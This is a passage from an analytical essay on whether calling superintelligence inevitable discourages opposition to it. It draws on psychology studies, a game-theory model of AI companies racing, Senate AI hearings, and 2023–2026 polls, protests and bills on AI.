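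Hardly anyone reasons this way. A person who hears "nobody can stop it" may just lose interest, without asking whether the speaker means the chance of stopping it is zero or one in a thousand. But most people have never considered doing anything about superintelligence, so they have no interest or confidence in a campaign to lose. The people most exposed to this kind of discouragement are probably those who are already worried and are wondering whether to help.

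Bandura also argued that people tend to become apathetic when they have little faith in their collective influence and feel that the political system ignores them. People who distrust the government but still believe in their collective influence are more likely to turn to confrontation. Telling campaigners that Congress will never stop AI could therefore lead some to give up and others to take confrontational action, such as protesting at data centers.

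### Coming to like what is coming

People sometimes find good points in something unpleasant that they expect to get. Psychologists call this rationalization, and the term also covers the reverse case, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If this happens with AI, people who hear that superintelligence is coming might stop objecting because they mind it less. Bill Joy recalled feeling calmer about nanotechnology once its progress seemed inevitable, which fits this pattern, though he had liked the idea from the start.

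Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested the idea in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five invented forecasts, which ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans and Democrats both liked their own candidate less when he seemed likely to lose. Republicans also liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win. Democrats showed a similar trend toward Bush, but it was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who supported neither party, ratings didn't shift with the forecast.

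People might like a leading candidate simply for being popular, so the second study used an outcome that didn't depend on popular support. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. Each student read about either an increase or a cut, which was either large or small. When the change was large, students rated it as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was an increase, though they still much preferred cuts. When the change was small, its likelihood made no difference to their ratings.

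People seem to rationalize only what matters to them, so being worried about an outcome doesn't appear to stop them from rationalizing it. But the studies measured how much people liked an outcome, not what they did about it. A Democrat who comes to dislike Bush slightly less will still vote for Gore. Kay and colleagues also point out that people sometimes rebel against conditions they might have learned to accept, and that researchers don't know the limits of rationalization.

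In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reported three field studies of how people respond when an expected change takes effect. The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 in the following week, and the later group was more favorable. The groups were very small and consisted of different people, so this result alone proves little.

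The second study was better designed. Shortly before a law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places. Then 127 of them answered again two days before the ban, and 121 answered two days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that those who answered after the ban gave lower figures for their earlier smoking in the forbidden places, while those who answered before it gave about the same figures as the first time. The smokers seem to have adjusted their memories to make the ban feel like less of a loss.

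In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to view him more positively than before as to view him more negatively. The shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration and people who said they had learned nothing new about him. Laurin had published her analysis plan in advance, which makes this the most convincing of the three studies.

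In all three cases, attitudes or memories shifted when the event became real, although everyone had known for weeks that it was coming. This suggests that people will rationalize the AI they already live with, such as a chatbot their employer makes them use, more readily than a superintelligence nobody has built. Laurin suspects that as something comes to feel real, people feel less able to change it and more able to adjust their own response to it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. That would connect liking an outcome to doing nothing about it, but she did not measure whether this happens.

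People who hear that superintelligence is inevitable could exaggerate its benefits or play down its danger, even if they are unlikely to start wanting human extinction. Suppose superintelligence is worth a risk of extinction of up to 1 − V₀/V₁, where V₀ is the value of the future without it and V₁ is the value of the future with an aligned one. By this rule, someone who thinks an aligned superintelligence would make the future 25% better should accept a risk of up to 20%. If he hears that it is coming anyway and persuades himself that it would make the future twice as good, he will accept up to 50%. To him, this would feel like changing his mind about the merits, so he might never notice that talk of inevitability had influenced him.

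### When people push back instead

Psychologists also have evidence for the opposite reaction, called reactance. When somebody threatens to take a freedom away, people often value it more and resist. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, studied when people resist and when they rationalize.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would save lives. One group read only this. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' opinion, those told the law was certain liked it more, and those told it was likely liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

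The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain to apply to them, and more when officials might still reject the ban. A very small chance of rejection had about as strong an effect as a reasonable one. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

If this carries over to AI, calling superintelligence "certain" and calling it "almost certain" could have opposite effects on listeners, with the second provoking more opposition. Most serious forecasters say it is almost certain.

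This evidence is limited, because the first experiment had only about 25 people in each group and some of its differences were barely significant. It is also hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students warmed to a large fee increase that was only 80% likely. People may resist losing a freedom but rationalize losing money, though Laurin and colleagues didn't test that. They do say that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize even when they are certain, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Building a machine that might kill everyone would seem to be another such change.

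There are signs that people are resisting the AI they already have. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, reports that 70% of people in her institute's survey of the British public thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) argues that this feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment of the big technology companies. She points to copyright lawsuits, marches against data centers and tens of thousands of letters to members of Parliament about private data. These people are fighting over things that a court or a planning office can decide, so they may well feel powerless about AI in general but able to block a data center nearby. This doesn't show whether anyone would resist superintelligence in the same way. The unsigned note *Reactance and future narratives* reports that, as of early 2026, nobody had directly tested whether people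 resist more when they hear that a future will come than when they hear that it could.

### A prophecy that makes itself true

Talk of inevitability can also change what people do just by changing what they expect others to do, even if it doesn't make them feel helpless or resigned.

Take two companies that must each decide whether to stop or race. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

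| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies are best off if both stop. The worst result is to stop alone, because the company loses its business and still faces whatever its rival builds. If q is the probability that the other company stops, then stopping is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Stopping is therefore better when:

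4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3

Suppose each company starts out 80% sure that the other will stop. Stopping is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both stop. Then a respected expert announces that no company will ever stop, and each lowers its estimate to 60%. Stopping is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. The expert's prediction came true only because the companies believed it. Each company will also see that its rival raced and conclude that it was right to distrust that rival.

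A public statement does more damage than private doubts would. A company that reads the expert's forecast in a newspaper knows that its rival has read it too, so it has to worry about its rival's confidence as well as its own. The problem gets worse with more companies. If a company has five rivals and needs all of them to stop, it has to be more than 92% sure of each one (0.92⁵ ≈ 2/3), assuming that they decide independently, and very little pessimism is enough to push its confidence below that level.

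But this depends on the payoffs. If the 3 were a 5, racing while the other company stops would be the best result. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for every value of q, so both companies would race even if each were certain that the other would stop. Neither an expert calling the race inevitable nor an inspiring speech about trust would change their choice. A penalty would help. If a treaty imposed a fine worth 2 on any company that raced alone, the 5 would become a 3 again, and expectations would again affect the choice.

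Great fear can also make a company's expectations about its rival irrelevant. Suppose both companies are sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Then every result except both stopping is worth 0. Stopping is better if there is any chance that the other company will stop, and no worse if there isn't. So predicting a race does harm only when companies are frightened enough to prefer a joint halt but not frightened enough to stop whatever their rivals do. Amodei's conditional promise to stop and his worry about authoritarian rivals suggest that Anthropic is in roughly that position.

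A company can also make itself less vulnerable to the prophecy by stopping and then resuming if nobody follows, as Irving proposed. Suppose that in the original game this lets a company that stops alone catch up most of the way, so it gets 1.8 instead of 0. Stopping is then worth 4q + 1.8(1 − q), which beats racing whenever q is above about 17%. A company that thinks its rival will probably race should still try stopping for a while, because it has little to lose. This works only if the company can restart before its rival gets too far ahead, and it has less time to do so the closer AI is to improving itself.

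### One person's doubts

People need different amounts of encouragement to join a protest, strike or mass resignation. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described each person by a threshold, the number of others who have to act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

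Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds range from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still protests, but nobody is willing to join a protest of one, so it ends there. The average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would report a mass uprising in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does. If only a few employees resign from an AI company in protest, their colleagues may be content, or they may be waiting for others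 to resign first.

Talk of inevitability could raise people's thresholds, because a person who doubts that a protest can succeed will want more support before risking a job on it. The effect depends on whose thresholds rise. In the original crowd, suppose everyone with a threshold of 50 or more hears that AI is inevitable and adds ten. The first 50 people still join, but the next person now waits for 60 others to join, so half the crowd stays out. If the talk instead adds just one to everyone's threshold, nobody acts, because the person who would have started now waits for someone else.

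One more person can also make a protest spread. If the crowd whose protest failed had included one more person with a threshold of 0, everyone would have joined. In this model, with his parting question to his colleagues at Anthropic about whether to put their heads down, Jacob Coxon was trying to lower the thresholds of the people who might act next.

Real crowds don't have exactly one person at each threshold, and friends often decide together, so a gap at one threshold is less likely to stop others from acting than it is in the model. The model also assumes that people can see how many others have acted. Employees who complain privately to their managers don't prompt anyone else to act, because their coworkers can't see the complaints.

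A more serious problem is that seeing others act doesn't always encourage people. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming protest against the government and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, they told a randomly chosen group how many students actually planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to. Apparently they felt they weren't needed at a big protest.

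If campaigners against AI are like these students, talk about how few people are willing to act could prompt some of them to act. That seems plausible for a march or a petition, where one more person adds little once the crowd is large. It is less plausible for resigning from a well-paid job, which is much easier when others do it too, or for a firm that would lose its market by stopping alone. And a student who believed that no protest of any size could succeed would have no reason to join one.

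### "Someone else will build it"

This effect concerns the people who build AI and those who could pass laws about it, whereas the other effects concern people who might act against it. A developer who feels guilty about dangerous work can ease that guilt by thinking that someone else would do it anyway. This thought is the tranquilizer that Weizenbaum described, and Coxon's account of his former colleagues fits this.

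The excuse that someone else would do the work doesn't hold for a group, even when it is true of each member. A company can replace one AI engineer within weeks, but it would probably be in serious trouble if a third of its research staff left together.

The excuse that somebody else would do the same work just as soon can change a developer's behavior only if she has qualms about the work and is easy to replace. An engineer who expects AI to cure cancer doesn't need the excuse, and someone who is there for the salary may not either. The few hundred researchers whom Scher and colleagues consider critical can't easily use it, and they are presumably also the people whose departure would matter most.

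Legislators' version of this belief is that no law would pass or that no law would work. The Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 are the best-documented case. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings of a Judiciary subcommittee. She grouped passages by theme and analyzed what the speakers seemed to take for granted about AI. She found three shared ideas: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

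Nvidia's William Dally put inevitability most plainly, telling the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Yet industry witnesses also warned that the wrong rules could hold back innovation. Leach calls this a contradiction, since something unstoppable shouldn't need protecting from regulators. The witnesses could reply that AI will arrive whatever Congress does, but that Congress can still decide whether American companies build it. Dally did want to preserve the American lead. That position is consistent, but it is also the "someone else will build it" argument applied to countries.

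At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, considered the experts' call for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Unlike a commentator, Blumenthal could have helped write the rules, so he was partly predicting his own conduct.

Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how the senators saw their role, but her method can't establish that. A thematic reading of transcripts shows which ideas came up and who expressed them, not whether one person's words changed another person's mind. Blumenthal may have doubted that a pause would happen because he knew how hard it is to get anything through the Senate. He may have had those doubts before the hearings began.

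The order of events also weakens her account. Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image as Dally, that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal's remark also came before Dally testified, at a hearing whose three witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter calling for a pause. If testimony were the main influence on Blumenthal that day, he had as much reason to move toward a pause as away from it.

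Another reader might also have sorted the passages differently, and Leach doesn't mention a second person who checked her coding. To better test for cause and effect, a researcher could compare what senators said about a pause before and after they heard industry witnesses, or send some legislative offices a briefing that calls AI inevitable and others the same briefing without that claim. The transcripts do show that senators could have used the idea that AI is inevitable as a reason not to consider a pause, and that at least one reached the conclusion it would support.

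### Preparing instead of preventing

Someone who gives up on stopping superintelligence might still work on alignment, defenses against engineered diseases, or support for people who lose their jobs. Safety research is useful only if somebody builds dangerous AI, so a person whose estimate of that rises from 50% to 90% should value such research 1.8 times as much. On this reasoning, talk of inevitability should lead people to work on safety.

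Some people who doubt that anyone can stop AI are clearly not passive. Amodei has been moving staff to safety work, and the AI Futures Project has drawn up a plan for a long delay.

But moving effort from prevention to preparation can still be a mistake. If alignment researchers will succeed in time, an extra researcher may do more good than an extra campaigner. If they won't, the extra researcher achieves little, and the campaigner was working on the only thing that could have helped. The argument for stopping applies to this second case. Someone who accepts that argument but switches to safety research because he has heard that nobody can stop AI will be working on a problem he believes nobody can solve in time.

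## What experiments and public conduct show

People who hear that AI is inevitable might give up, come to like the idea, push back or turn to safety research. An experiment could establish which reaction is most common. Researchers would give everyone the same account of the dangers of superintelligence. They would then tell one group that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, another that governments could still prevent it, and a third nothing about how likely it is. They would count how many people in each group signed a real petition or wrote to a legislator.

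As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether calling AI inevitable makes people less likely to sign a petition to stop it. Such an experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. If 10% of people signed when they heard nothing about inevitability, and 8% signed when told that AI is inevitable, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 9,600 across three groups. At least one experiment on political messages about AI has been larger than that.

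Nobody has yet run an experiment testing whether calling AI inevitable makes people passive, so the evidence has to come from studies of other threats, studies of other messages about AI, and what the public has done.

### The closest designs

The most similar experiment is about climate change. People often explain inaction on climate by saying that evolution left humans badly equipped to handle distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail* (2026) suggests that this explanation may contribute to inaction by making it seem natural. The plan was to have people read the explanation, an account of successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text, and then to measure their fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policies and intentions to act. The abstract for an August conference describes the design but gives no results. Any results would apply only indirectly to AI, because the claim that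 people won't act is different from the claim that acting won't work.

The closest work on AI is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). FrameWorks, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Most participants read a short message about AI and then rated statements such as "I am optimistic that we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI." That statement measures collective efficacy, but the messages were about how AI works and the biases it picks up from data, not whether anyone could stop AI.

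*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute guide for campaigners, recommends explaining that AI is different from human intelligence, which it says reduces fatalism. Much of the support for this seems to come from interviews and from focus groups with 36 people. The guide reports that some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured to hear that it isn't conscious, and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control.

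This is a problem for anyone worried about superintelligence, because the message made people less fatalistic by making them less afraid. MIRI's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, any more than Stockfish has to be conscious to win at chess. A campaigner who used this message to show people that they could stop a dangerous AI might instead persuade them that AI isn't dangerous.

### Fatalism about COVID-19

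On March 27, 2020, two psychologists at Acadia University in Canada tested a fully fatalistic message about COVID-19. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analyzed answers from 851 American adults in three groups. Two groups read an opinion piece that opened by calling COVID-19 a killer. In the fatalistic version, the writer then argued that the virus was unstoppable and said he would rather let it run its course. In the optimistic version, he argued that social distancing had worked in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. The third group read nothing.

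Everyone then rated 16 statements that measured fatalism about the virus, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading." They also rated 11 statements about whether they would keep their distance, stay isolated and support lockdowns. The more fatalistic people were, the less they supported these measures. The correlation was −0.78, which is very strong for psychology and means that the two scores share about 61% of their variation.

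Fatalism may have reduced people's support, but the correlation could have other explanations. People who hated lockdowns might have persuaded themselves that lockdowns were useless, so that their opposition caused their fatalism. Distrust of the government could also have produced both. The two questionnaires also overlapped. One of the "fatalism" statements was that social distancing is not a good way to fight the virus, and the support questions asked whether people planned to keep their distance. Anyone who doubted distancing for purely medical reasons would have scored as both fatalistic and unsupportive.

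Random assignment avoids these problems because chance decided who read which message. The table shows each message's effect compared with reading nothing, measured in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Message | Effect on fatalism | Effect on support for countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Optimistic | −0.22 | +0.21 |

The fatalistic message made people slightly more fatalistic, but the experiment found no effect on their support. It was too small to establish that calling AI inevitable leaves support unchanged. If the correlation between fatalism and support were entirely causal, raising fatalism by 0.17 should have lowered support by about 0.13 (0.17 × 0.78). With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.17 in either direction, and the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of −0.13.

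Hayes and Clerk suggest that the message made some readers give up and made others resist being told to, and that these effects canceled out. This would fit the earlier experiments on reactance. However, the 95% range for their estimate of the discouraging effect just includes zero, and none of the personality traits they measured predicted which way a reader would react. The writer of the fatalistic piece had also recommended letting the virus spread, so readers may have been rejecting his advice rather than his forecast.

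The optimistic message is more useful to campaigners. It opened with the same deaths, and its readers reported feeling more insecure than people who had read nothing, but they were also more willing to help. So people can be both frightened and willing to act, at least when they hear that something works. A campaigner against superintelligence might get a similar result by explaining how inspectors could find AI chips. But the effect was small and was only on what people said they would do. People could also help slow the virus just by staying at home, which wouldn't slow AI.

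### Climate doom

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether frightening people backfires. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) had half of a group of 521 British adults watch a short video about how headlines manipulate emotions, for instance by changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". The other half watched a video about drawing. Both halves then saw a simulated social media feed that mixed ordinary climate headlines with extreme ones.

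The warning video made people much better at telling doom headlines from ordinary ones (d = 0.68). On a seven-point scale, people who had seen it rated the doom headlines 5.34 for manipulativeness, compared with 4.40 among those who had seen the drawing video. The two groups rated ordinary headlines almost the same. The warning group also shared fewer doom headlines and disliked more of them.

O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who considered the doom headlines more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their own carbon emissions. Each extra point of perceived manipulation was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that doom messages may undermine action and that campaigners should reconsider using them.

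This conclusion goes further than the data. Everyone in the study saw doom headlines, so it can't show what people would have intended without them. Right-leaning participants found climate headlines of both kinds more manipulative, and politics could easily explain their intentions too. The experiment also contains some evidence against a causal link. The warning video raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points, which should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 if perceived manipulation were the cause. Instead, intentions were slightly higher in the group that saw the video, at 3.32 compared with 3.28. The video might have offset the expected drop by encouraging people in some other way, but nothing in the results requires that explanation.

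In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment on other climate messages, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. According to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), they compared 11 interventions on four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. People screened pages of numbers, and each page they finished paid for planting a real tree.

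One of the 11 interventions used alarming facts to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the 11 got people to do more of the tedious work, and several made them do less. A campaigner who judges a doom message only by shares can therefore overestimate how much work it gets people to do.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave 3,055 of the participants a harder test, in which they earned donations for a climate charity or a food charity by clicking boxes quickly, at up to 95% of their personal maximum. Two interventions consistently increased effort for the climate charity. One made the effects of climate change feel closer to home, and the other presented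 climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect people's way of life. An intervention about past successes of collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, did not consistently increase effort. It should have done better if people mainly lacked a belief in collective power.

### When politicians talk about AI and jobs

The largest of these experiments on AI tested how people react when a politician raises the subject. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most of them read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. An optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, a pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one called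 the future uncertain and made both promises. A comparison group of 3,304 people read no statement.

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI. The statements changed these figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
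| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign anything. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Perhaps hearing that the future is uncertain made them unsure what to ask for. They may also have felt less need to act after a politician promised to deal with the problem. But the promise can't be the whole explanation, because the pessimistic politician also made one and didn't put people off signing.

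The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is accurate for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic one increased demand for intervention without measurably reducing engagement. If pessimism about AI made people passive, that statement should have reduced engagement the most. However, the pessimism was about jobs, and the pessimistic politician believed the government could help. None of the statements included a claim that action was useless, so the experiment can't settle whether calling AI inevitable makes people passive.

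In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey, so stated intentions may be a poor guide to action. The researchers couldn't tell which statement those signers had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on views about policy. However, reading one paragraph from an invented politician is weak exposure compared with years of hearing technology executives call AI unstoppable.

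### Opposition since 2023

Outside the laboratory, people have heard for years that AI is unavoidable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines Senate hearings in which industry witnesses frequently suggested this. If hearing it generally made people passive, there should be little opposition by now.

In a 2023 American survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48.9% thought AI was developing too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and about 71% supported regulation to slow it down. Later polls used different questions, so they can't show a precise trend, but they also found majority support for regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed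 more slowly. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* finds that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% have confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. People who favor regulation are also more likely to vote than those who don't.

Some people limit their use of AI even though they think it is hard to avoid. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June deliberately limit how much AI they use. In the same survey, 70% thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible, so at least 12% must be in both groups (42 + 70 − 100). However, people who limit their use do so mostly for privacy and security reasons, and limiting one's own use is much easier than stopping a company from training a model.

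The biggest protests are about data centers. More than 800 American community groups in 49 states now oppose them, and the number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Their opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Most opponents are fighting over water, noise and electricity bills, but because superintelligence would need data centers, they may be slowing it down without meaning to.

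Protests about catastrophic risk are far smaller. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organizers call it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a crowd that extended well beyond people who follow AI news. Campaigners marched in London again in November.

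AI was also an issue in the American midterm elections that month. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favored AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly.

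Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* compares. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
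- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act is the closest to pacing as Amodei describes it, and none would end frontier development outright. None is law yet, and September's White House accord is voluntary, so neither the proposals nor the accord could hold back a company determined to continue.

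On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, they want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

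### What growing opposition can't show

This evidence rules out the strongest form of the passivity objection, that talk of inevitability stops people from acting, but such talk may still mean that fewer people act than otherwise would. Opposition also grew because AI became more capable, more familiar and more threatening to jobs, and nobody knows how large it would have been if executives had never called AI inevitable.

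Growth in the number of campaigners can't show by itself whether calling AI inevitable makes people passive. Suppose the number rises by 60%. AI's spread might have doubled it while talk of inevitability put off a fifth of those people (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). The total would be about the same if AI's spread had raised the number by a third and the talk had increased it by a further fifth (1.33 × 1.2 ≈ 1.6).

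Local disputes over data centers might offer a better comparison. Officials sometimes tell residents that a data center is already decided and sometimes that the decision is still open, so researchers could compare how many people turn up to object in each case. The comparison could mislead, because officials may be quicker to say the matter is decided where they expect little resistance.

People may be more active against data centers than against superintelligence because a local council can reject a data center. But they may also find a data center easier to picture, or not believe that superintelligence would kill them. We can't tell from the size of the London march which of these explanations is right.

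### The same charge against the people giving the warnings

Campaigners who accuse the AI industry of spreading fatalism face the same accusation. If people give up when they hear that AI is inevitable, they might also give up when they hear that it will kill everyone.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare MIRI's essay *The Problem* with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and a statement by DAIR, a research institute that concentrates on AI's present harms. They argue that all three schools of thought treat the path of technology as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies people consider. They say believers in existential risk regard human-level AI as unavoidable, which directs attention toward speculative dangers and control by experts. They find a different fatalism among some critics of present-day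 AI, who think its harms go so deep that governing it is futile.

The obvious reply is that MIRI's warning is conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, doesn't predict that anyone will build it. The title gives a reason not to build it, just as "If you drink this, you will die" gives a reason not to drink. Under the earlier rule for when a person acts, the warning raises the value of success without lowering the chance that acting will succeed. MIRI's estimate of the chance of extinction is also conditional, since it applies only if governments don't intervene.

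Oldenburg and Papyshev's account supports this reply. They report that MIRI wants a coordinated international response to halt or strictly regulate AI, with an "off switch" as a symbol of human oversight. MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought the outcome was fixed. It is close to certain about what an unaligned superintelligence would do, but that leaves open whether people will build one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also judge each school largely by a single text. Their examples of people who consider human-level AI unavoidable include Max Tegmark, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

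The charge is stronger against some of Yudkowsky's other writing. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, in which he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and should aim to die with a little more dignity. Despite the date, many readers took the despair seriously. In his added note to the TIME article, he said he expected everyone to die, with no condition attached. A reader could reasonably conclude that it was too late. Yudkowsky himself did not, since he defined dignity as improving humanity's chances, however slightly, and has kept campaigning.

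### Whether frightening people works

Psychologists have tested frightening messages about many topics, mostly health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 27,372 people and found that the messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior (d = 0.29). The messages worked better when they included ways to respond to the danger, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. This is considerable evidence against the idea that fear makes people passive. But hardly anybody can act on a warning about superintelligence as directly as a smoker can act on a health warning by quitting.

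Evidence on AI is more limited. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one. An alarming message can therefore increase support for stopping AI, though this one was about faked campaign material, not extinction.

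Two studies suggest that warning about extinction is a poor way to recruit the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw several sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

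*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 experiment by the British nonprofit Social Change Lab. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The study also measured actual behavior, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

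These rankings show that messages about other subjects do better than messages about extinction, but not that warnings of extinction make people passive. Showing that would require a comparison with people who received no warning. Trippenbach and colleagues' method always ranks one message as the least compelling, even if all 18 are effective, so a message can come last and still persuade some people to act.

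The harm that worries people most may also differ from the one that gets them to act. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

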